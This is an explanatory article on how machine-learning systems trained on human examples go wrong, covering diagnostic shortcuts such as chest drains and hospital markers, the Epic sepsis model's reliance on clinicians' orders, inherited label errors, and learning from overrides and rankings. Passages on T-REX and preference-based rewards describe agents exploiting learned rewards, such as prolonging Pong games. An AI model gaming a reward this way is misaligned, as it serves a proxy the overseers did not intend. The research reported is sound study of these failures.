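A diagnostic network that reads single images has no previous action to copy, but other people's actions leave traces in the images. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then calculated the AUC (area under the curve) separately for collapsed lungs with and without a drain. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.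 The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflects how the network did on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was worst at finding untreated collapses, which can be fatal.

The split does not prove that the network used the drain, because lungs that need a drain may also have collapsed further, which would make the collapse easier to spot. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently on men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common, the difference in performance was no longer significant. Some difference may remain, but the result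 is hard to explain if the network did not use drains.

A network can also detect which hospital took an image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

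Zech and colleagues found that ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the images from each one, partly from details such as the markers that label left and right. When they scored the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its 0.931 AUC on the combined images therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

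The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network scored higher on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

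### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Version 1 calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes from the patient's record. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model to predict when a clinician would intervene, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could predict that clinicians suspected sepsis from the antibiotics they had already ordered because of that suspicion.

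Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

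For each hospitalization, the researchers took the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. A score of six or more, the hospital's own threshold, counted as an alert.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
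| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance in the period when a warning would have given clinicians new information. Its performance depended most on scores from after clinicians ordered blood cultures, which they do when they strongly suspect an infection. The AUC was 0.53 using only scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before the fluids order.

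An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so part of the fall would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that missing data and earlier timing explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and that reliance on clinicians' orders explains the rest. Removing the orders from its inputs would therefore not be enough to make the Epic model useful before treatment.

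The study covered one medical centre, and orders are an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a clinician may order a lactate test as a routine precaution. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had published evidence of the model's benefits to patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. Both findings can be true, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment if it reaches a nurse or pharmacist who has not yet acted.

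### What Epic changed

Epic had released version 2 of its sepsis model before Kamran and colleagues published their results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the release to November 2022 and describes two main changes. Each hospital system now trains the model on its own patients, and the label is now Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company says this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

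The new label does not fully separate the patient's illness from the clinicians' behaviour. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records commonly treat orders for cultures and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection, and version 2 still takes medication and procedures as inputs. The label may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the onset two hours ahead would still be five hours late by their standard.

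Later results look better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2 across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It also reports many false alarms and large differences between institutions. An AUC in that range is not conclusive by itself, since version 1 reached 0.87 in the Michigan results when the whole stay counted. TechTarget describes a broader review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025, in which no tool had an average AUC above 0.79.

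### Tests that expose the fault

The most direct test is to change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone. Bansal and colleagues ran ChauffeurNet through 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it was responding to the signs and vehicles in those scenarios. The test is harder to do with X-rays, because someone would have to erase the drain convincingly, and the network might respond to traces of the editing.

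Splitting results by subgroup needs no editing, but someone has to think of the right subgroup. The radiologist found the drains by looking through the network's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a clustering program, which grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal representation of them. It produced a high-error group in which 17% of images showed drains and a low-error group in which 84% did, so it could have pointed a reviewer to the problem. The same program found no useful division in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their internal representations may not preserve the differences a reviewer needs to find. Splitting by recorded attributes such as age or sex misses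 anything that nobody recorded.

A performance gap between subgroups doesn't always mean the system learned a shortcut. A hip-fracture detector in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see.

Kamran and colleagues cut off the data at the moment the human acted. This works when the suspected cue is a consequence of the action. A driving version would score the network only on frames where the driver starts or stops braking. Agreement for the network that copied the brake light would then fall from 99.7% to zero.

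Larger medical models still have failures that an average hides. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models that take images and text, and found that performance dropped sharply on particular findings. It repeated its main test on pneumothorax images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, so unreliable labels are a less likely explanation. The models may have relied on a shortcut, or they may never have learned to recognize the findings at all. Telling these explanations apart would take images of the same finding with and without the suspected cue.

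## Copying the teacher's own mistakes

A network that copies its teacher accurately and responds to the right cues can still go wrong because the teacher was wrong. Whether it repeats a mistake depends largely on the kind of mistake. Slips are irregular, as when a grader overlooks a tiny bleed that she would notice on a second look, or a driver brakes late because a child in the back seat is shouting. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case. For example, five graders from one department may all overlook the same faint swelling. People also break rules on purpose, as drivers usually do when they go 38 in a 30 mph zone.

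In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) attribute inconsistent labels from highly experienced clinicians to a mixture of bias, judgement and slips. Behavioural cloning treats all of these labels as correct answers, and it is rarely possible to tell from the data which ones reflect judgement and which reflect bias or slips.

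### When a student outperforms its teachers

Suppose five readers each decide whether a scan shows disease. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}\ \approx\ 0.942 .$$

A majority vote of five independent readers, each right 80% of the time, is right 94% of the time. Now suppose the readers share a blind spot, a kind of case that makes up 10% of the total and that all five get wrong. To still be right 80% of the time overall, each reader must be right in 88.9% (0.8/0.9) of the other cases. If their errors in those cases are independent, the vote is right in 98.8% of them, which is 89% of all cases. Adding readers barely helps, because the vote can never be right in more than 90% of cases. Without the blind spot, a vote of 25 readers who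 are each right 80% of the time would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Agreement rates do not reveal the shared blind spot. Two readers who share it agree in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for two independent readers, so the group whose vote is less accurate looks more reliable. When all five readers in a group agree, they are wrong about one time in a thousand if they are independent and one time in six if they share the blind spot.

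A network can take this kind of vote without ever seeing five readings of the same scan. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the conditions. If each case gets its label from one of *k* teachers picked at random, a network that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their answers:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x),$$

where *f_i*(*y*|*x*) is the chance that teacher *i* gives answer *y* in case *x*. A network that picks its answers at random in proportion to these probabilities does only as well as the average teacher. A network that always gives its most probable answer is in effect taking a majority vote.

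Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks on moves from online games by players up to a maximum rating, and varied how strongly each network favoured its most probable moves. When this preference was strong, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions. But a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who often makes mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In common positions, the higher-rated group's moves were indeed less varied, so there was less to correct by favouring the most probable ones.

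The effect can be much larger with simulated experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), each of 100 experts knew only 20% of a set of facts, and a network trained on their answers got over 80% of questions right. But the researchers made the experts' errors independent, and real teachers' errors may not be.

Random errors can be frequent without doing much damage. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels with randomly chosen wrong digits. It misread 1.0% of new digits when all the training labels were correct, 2.3% when half were wrong and 8.2% when 80% were wrong. Even at 80%, the correct digit was still the most common label, because each of the nine wrong digits received only about 9% of the labels. If every wrong label for a 7 had been a 1, the network would, at that rate, have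 learned to read 7s as 1s. Random errors still waste data. Training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on 60,000 labels of which 80% were wrong.

Steering networks commonly output a single angle, so they average their teachers' actions rather than choosing the most common one. Occasional errors to the left and right still cancel out, but if the teachers all tend to cut left-hand bends, the network learns to do the same.

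### Disagreement among clinicians

When doctors graded the retinal photographs that Guan and colleagues studied on a five-point scale, different doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. Doctors who graded a photograph twice repeated their earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors disagree with themselves because of slips and borderline cases. They disagree with each other more often, which suggests that they also differ consistently, for example in how strictly they grade. A network trained on grades from enough doctors can average out much of both kinds of variation. Neither figure measures the errors that all the doctors share, because shared errors count as agreement.

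Instead of voting, a group of readers can adjudicate, which means discussing their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared three retinal specialists' individual grades with the consensus they later reached. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Taking their majority vote raised this to 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion.

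Three readers with those sensitivities and independent errors would catch 87–89% by voting, so the vote did about as well as anyone could expect. Discussion helped in ways that voting couldn't. For example, the specialists learned to recognize marks such as the lesion-like spot that dust on a lens can leave on many photographs. But they discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so if all three had overlooked the same lesion, the image would have counted as healthy.

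Adjudication also takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues trained their network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, and used the 3,737 development images with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as image resolution.

Guan and colleagues tried giving more weight to better teachers. Their network separately predicted the grade each of 30 doctors would give, with one further output for all the remaining doctors combined. Averaging these predictions reduced the share of wrong grades from 23.8% to 21.9%, measured against an adjudicated consensus. Learning a weight for each doctor reduced it to 20.6%. Each weight depended on how much the doctor's predicted grades helped to match other doctors' grades. The method could therefore give less weight to a doctor who correctly recognized a sign that everyone else missed.

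### Wrong labels from correct reports

A label can be wrong even when the clinician was right. The large public collections of chest X-rays get most of their labels from software that searches radiologists' reports for diagnoses. In an example from *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), the software labelled an image as pneumonia although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

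Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, and with 49% and 50% of those in CheXpert, which comes from Stanford. They disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images, so some of the disputed labels may be right. The researchers also checked the original reports for 70 disputed CheXpert images, and 64 of the reports supported the radiologist who had objected. Most of these errors therefore arose when software converted a report into a label.

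The sample contained equal numbers of images from six categories, so the percentages don't estimate the error rate of the whole collections. The audit also didn't test whether networks reproduce these errors. But more data won't remove them, because the software misreads the same phrase the same way each time. They should be easier to correct than a radiologist's own errors, because a developer can improve the software and rerun it on the old reports.

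### Skin images that people and networks both misread

A network and a group of doctors can fail on the same images even if the network didn't learn the mistakes from doctors. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained networks of five designs to classify dermatoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of skin lesions. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, the expected number would have been about three at most.

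Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 images that every network had misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the labels 66.2% of the time on the correctly classified images and 29.6% of the time on the misclassified ones. They also agreed with one another less often on the misclassified images.

The researchers could trace the source of the labels for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those came from examining tissue under a microscope. Networks trained on such labels had little chance to copy dermatologists' misreadings. A more likely explanation is that many of the images don't contain enough information for a diagnosis. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 images because of blur or other defects, and poor images were more common in the difficult group. The two groups also had different mixes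 of diseases, which makes the accuracy figures harder to compare.

A similar pattern appears in a 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, in which language models rated how ill patients were from written case descriptions. The models disagreed with anaesthetists mainly on the cases where the anaesthetists disagreed with each other.

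To test whether networks inherit their teachers' mistakes, researchers would need two groups of teachers who make different, known mistakes on the same images. If the network trained by each group repeated its own teachers' mistakes but not the other group's, the difficulty of the images could not explain the result.

### Speeding, close following and rolling stops

Majority voting removes slips but makes common bad habits worse. Suppose 70% of drivers roll slowly through a particular stop sign when nothing is coming. A network that copies each action as often as drivers take it will roll through 70% of the time, but one that always picks the most common action will roll through every time. Averaging doesn't fix speeding either, because if most drivers on a road exceed the limit by 5 to 10 mph, their average speed will probably be illegal too.

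Close following is hard to detect from its outcomes. At 70 mph, a driver who leaves a one-second gap is about 31 metres behind the car in front. Nearly every recording of this ends without a collision, so the recordings don't train the network to leave a longer gap. Outcome labels, discussed in the next section, are of limited use when the bad outcome is so rare.

In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could take them through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. This rolling stop was a programmed option, although it looks like a learned habit. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, it happened only if the driver had enabled the function, the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the function with a software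 update and reported that it knew of no related crashes or injuries.

Tesla's engineers may well have had human drivers in mind when they wrote those conditions, but the recall is not evidence that a network learned the habit from recordings. A learned habit would also have been harder to remove, because a developer can't simply switch it off and has to retrain the network on different examples or add a separate rule that overrides it. Federal investigators have since examined traffic violations by newer Tesla software, but a violation alone doesn't show whether the software learned it from drivers.

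### Choosing which drivers to copy

Developers try to keep systems from learning bad habits mainly by selecting good driving to train them on, but outsiders can't verify most of what developers say about this selection. The only evidence that Tesla selects well-driven clips is a project member's statement, with no rejection rate and no comparison with a network trained on unselected clips. Waymo's description of its manual driving as "high-quality" is equally unverified. Wayve used its own employees as drivers early on, but that doesn't show how well they drove.

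Another weakness of Musk's five-star Uber standard is that passengers mostly judge comfort and punctuality. A passenger might give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction without stopping.

A developer could instead filter clips by measurements the car already records, such as its speed relative to the limit, its lowest speed at a stop line and the gap to the car ahead. This wouldn't depend on a labeller's taste, but it could cause causal confusion again. If drivers come to a complete stop mainly when there is cross traffic, the clips that pass the filter will mostly show cross traffic, and the network could learn to stop for other cars and ignore the sign. The developer would also need exceptions for justified violations, such as crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry.

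Filters that look for unusual data are poorly suited to catching common bad habits. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes one such filter for robot tasks such as moving objects with an arm. It measures how isolated each recorded action is from similar ones, labels the less isolated half as clean, and uses that half to train a model that repairs the rest. The researchers report better results than earlier methods for several kinds of noise. But the method assumes that at least half of the data is clean. If most drivers roll through stop signs, such a filter could mark the complete stops as faulty and change them into rolling ones.

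### When the system influences its teachers

Once clinicians use a diagnostic system, its errors can affect their labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

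If a developer trained the next version of a system on ratings like these, most of the labels would be wrong in the cases that the old version misread. Where the wrong ratings matched the old suggestion, a network that learned the most common answer would repeat the mistake. Using several radiologists would not help much if they had all seen the suggestion, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. But the experiment used simulated suggestions, which were wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the percentages may not apply to a real product.

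*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* calls it a feedback loop when clinicians accept a wrong recommendation and the system learns it again. In at least one system in clinical use, according to work by Day and colleagues cited in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, classifications that the AI had influenced were used to retrain it. They also affected how well the updated model appeared to perform.

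Supervised driving could produce a similar loop. If a developer counts every stretch without an intervention as good driving, the training data will include whatever the supervisors tolerated, such as driving a few miles an hour over the limit.

The most reliable way to keep a system's errors out of the labels is to have people label some cases without seeing its answer. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* took this approach for its test data. Two expert radiologists outlined the tumours of eight test patients from scratch, while clinicians corrected an AI model's outlines for the 14 training patients. The test labels are therefore free of the model's influence, but the training labels may still contain errors that the clinicians missed.

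The retinal labelling system in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* always shows clinicians an AI-generated label first and requires two of them to review flagged cases. Its developers acknowledge that clinicians may confirm a wrong label, but have not yet studied how often this happens. They are especially concerned about microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. Clinicians find these hard to see even without a misleading label. In Krause and colleagues' study, missed microaneurysms caused 36% of the errors in the ophthalmologists' majority vote.

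*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who outline structures on scans, recommends watching for a sign that radiologists may be accepting an AI model's outlines too readily. The sign is that the model's outlines agree more and more closely with the corrected versions, and radiologists spend less time on corrections, even though the model hasn't changed. Easier cases could produce the same trend, so a hospital would still need some scans outlined from scratch to tell which explanation is right.

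## Using human mistakes as lessons

A system can learn what to avoid from a recorded mistake only if the developer can recognize the mistake and work out when it happened. Suppose a driver scrapes the kerb on a bend. The scrape is easy to detect, but the mistake may have been entering the bend too fast three seconds earlier. If the developer marks only the last half-second as bad, the system learns nothing about speed, but marking the whole preceding minute also teaches it to avoid a lot of ordinary driving.

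A mistake also carries less information than a good example. Knowing that a driver should not have steered left doesn't show whether the driver should have braked, gone straight or steered right. Most methods therefore combine mistakes with demonstrations, or with rules that score the alternatives.

### Learning from overrides

When a supervisor overrides a driving system, HG-DAgger learns only from the recovery, although the timing of the override also gives a rough idea of where the trouble began. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, describe a method that also learns from when the supervisor took over and when they didn't. It assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough, and returns control once it is good enough again. The method then sorts the recording as follows:

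- The system's driving counts as good enough, except for the last stretch before an override.
- That last stretch counts as bad.
- The supervisor's driving after the override counts as an example to copy.

The controller assigns a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) to each possible action *a* in situation *s*, and takes the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy these conditions as far as possible:

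$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{for good-enough driving}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{for bad driving}\\
Q(s,a_{\text{sup}}) &< Q(s,a') && \text{for the supervisor's action against any other } a'
\end{aligned}
$$

Where the supervisor did not step in, the system's action only has to stay below a fixed threshold, *B*, even if the supervisor would have acted differently.

Spencer and colleagues describe a fork where the supervisor always has to take over after a left turn and never after a right turn. A controller that keeps turning left but has learned the recovery perfectly makes no errors by HG-DAgger's measure, even though the supervisor has to intervene every time. Expert Intervention Learning marks the left turn itself as bad.

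The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right-hand corner. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so they marked the last 15 steps before each override, about three metres of driving, as bad. A behavioural cloning controller still collided after 1,680 samples of human driving. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 samples, 223 of them from the supervisor. Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 samples, 311 of them from the supervisor, so it learned more slowly than HG-DAgger on the real car, although it had learned faster in simulation.

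Expert Intervention Learning's advantage over HG-DAgger on the real car was smoother driving. The HG-DAgger controller weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to training data that consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. The evidence comes from one corner and a supervisor whom the researchers had trained to intervene consistently.

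Supervisors on public roads are unlikely to be so consistent. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a supervisor might take to notice a problem and react. A method that marks only the last second before the override as bad would then label the mistake itself as good enough. Unnecessary overrides cause the opposite error. If a driver takes over to use a different car park, the method marks acceptable driving as bad.

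Spencer and colleagues varied the supervisor's strictness in simulation. An overly strict supervisor had to drive more and kept the learner from reaching varied situations it could have learned from. An overly lenient one corrected the learner too rarely for it to improve. In a racing game, the researchers used a supervisor program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first but stopped improving.

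Missing overrides may be the hardest problem to detect, because the method counts the lack of an override as approval, even when the supervisor was looking at a phone. The same ambiguity arises when a radiologist edits a model-drafted report. Her edits show where she disagreed, but she may have left the other sentences unchanged because she agreed with them or because she was in a hurry.

### Ranking better and worse attempts

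A system can also learn from mistakes by comparing attempts of different quality. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which starts with a set of attempts ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment of an attempt, and training adjusts these rewards until better attempts have higher totals. If *R*(τ) is the total for attempt τ, the model's probability that attempt *j* is better than attempt *i* is

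$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}} .$$

Totals of 5 and 3 give a probability of 88%. Training maximises the probability of the correct order across many pairs. A reinforcement-learning program then practises the task to maximise the learned reward.

A system that learns from ranked demonstrations can outperform its teacher. Suppose a novice drives three laps of a track in 60, 50 and 40 seconds. Behavioural cloning would produce something like a typical lap. A reward function fitted to a ranking of these laps from slowest to fastest will probably favour speed, so it would score a 35-second lap above all three, even though nobody has driven one.

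In the main Atari experiments, T-REX learned from attempts by partly trained game-playing programs. It beat the best attempt in seven of eight games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best attempt scored 32. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players in five games, and T-REX clearly beat the best human attempt in three of them.

T-REX could learn from imperfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Online workers who compared videos of the Atari attempts ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the attempts in five of the eight games.

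Extrapolation fails when the learned reward tracks something that correlated with quality in the attempts but isn't what the teacher wanted. In Pong, T-REX learned to reward long games that neither side clearly won. In Hero it scored zero, although the best attempt had scored 13,235. Its most impressive result, in Q\*bert, is also odd. It scored over 32,000, against 800 for the best attempt, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, although the learned reward predicted scores poorly in that game.

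Testing the reward on held-back comparisons may not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that rewards learned from preferences could have almost no test error and still produce poor behaviour. Maximizing such a reward leads a program into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low, which is a form of causal confusion. For example, if the better drivers in a set of recordings braked earlier for junctions, a learned reward might favour braking earlier and earlier, until the car crawled towards every junction.

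Outright failures can help too, if someone sorts them by cause. Brown and colleagues cite a 2011 method by Grollman and Billard that learned only from failed attempts, but people first had to separate the attempts that overshot the goal from those that undershot it.

### Penalties for bad results

If a developer can define a bad result, nobody has to rank or override the system's actions. Bansal and colleagues used an early version of this approach in 2018, when they trained ChauffeurNet on displaced paths and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

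Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further and combined imitation with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their controller maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human data}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the reward the controller collects when it drives in simulation, with later rewards discounted by γ. The right-hand term is ordinary behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. The reward *R* contains only penalties for getting within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. For example, passing a parked car at 0.4 metres incurs a penalty of 0.6 points. The controller has to learn everything else, including traffic rules, from the human data.

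The researchers compared four methods on ten-second scenes, counting a scene as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. They used a separate model to pick out the most difficult scenes. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes:

| Method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all test scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
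| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation trains the controller to match human driving while it drives in simulation. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had about 31 failures in 1,200 scenes, compared with 51 for closed-loop imitation, which is the advertised 38% reduction. Across all test scenes, the combined method had slightly more failures than closed-loop imitation and covered less distance. Penalties seem to help most where human examples are scarce, as Lu and colleagues expected.

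The researchers also sorted 40 failures from each of these two methods by type. With the combined method, the car clipped objects less often (8 failures against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But another road user ran into the car after it had left the recorded path in 15 failures, compared with 6 for the other method. The other road users only replayed their recorded movements, so some of these collisions might not happen with drivers who react. Others may reflect a real problem, since a car that brakes unexpectedly can get hit from behind.

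How a developer defines a mistake strongly affects what a system learns from it. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) took a planner trained by imitation and ran it in recorded traffic. They collected the scenes in which it failed and trained it to prefer any path that broke none of their rules. When only collisions counted as mistakes, its collision rate on one dataset fell from 38% to 25%, but the car tended to stop somewhere safe and stay there. When getting stuck also counted, the rate fell to 10%, partly because stopped cars had been getting hit. On a larger benchmark, the improved planner still scored slightly lower than a simple rule-based one.

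### Unsafe paths and catastrophic failures

In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that ran, on average, between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human's path in a recorded scene but failed a safety check. They found at least one for 86% of the training scenes. Their method, NegWAM, penalizes the network for planning too close to these unsafe paths and separately trains it to rate the human's path above them. The penalty shrinks to zero as the plan reaches the human's path, so it shouldn't conflict with training the network to imitate the human.

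The researchers tested NegWAM on navhard, a set of difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100 on measures including collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The original network scored 37.7. Extra training without the unsafe paths raised this to 38.2, and NegWAM reached 40.4, so most of the improvement came from the unsafe paths. However, the researchers compared settings on navhard itself, where the alternatives scored between 39.0 and 39.8, so 40.4 probably slightly overstates NegWAM's performance.

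The closed-loop results are less encouraging. In HUGSIM, a simulator built from recorded drives, NegWAM scored 30.6 overall, compared with 27.2 for the earlier model it builds on. Nearly all of the gain came from easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell on the two hardest levels, from 16.1 to 14.2 and from 12.6 to 10.8, although a method meant to teach the limits of safe driving should help most in dangerous scenes.

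Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, focus on catastrophic failures instead of average scores. They define such a failure as a plan that scores zero on NAVSIM because the car would hit something, leave the road or go in the wrong direction. An existing planner, DiffusionDrive, had 653 such failures in 12,146 scenes (5.4%). DriveSafer reduced this to 340 (2.8%). It adds penalties during training and, during driving, generates variations on the planned path and picks the safest. Sural and Rajkumar don't report how much each part contributed.

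Most of the improvement was in staying on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The collision score barely changed (98.2 to 98.3), perhaps because a map shows where the road is, but avoiding a collision requires predicting what other people will do.

### Driving without human demonstrations

If rules can score any path, a developer may not need human demonstrations at all. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, tested this with a planner called ZTRS. For each recorded scene, it chooses from 16,384 candidate paths. A program gives every candidate a score based on rules for safety, progress and comfort, and training maximizes the expected score,

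$$\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\Psi(s,a),$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing path *a* in scene *s* and Ψ is the score. Because the program scores every candidate in advance, the planner doesn't have to stumble on good ones by trial and error.

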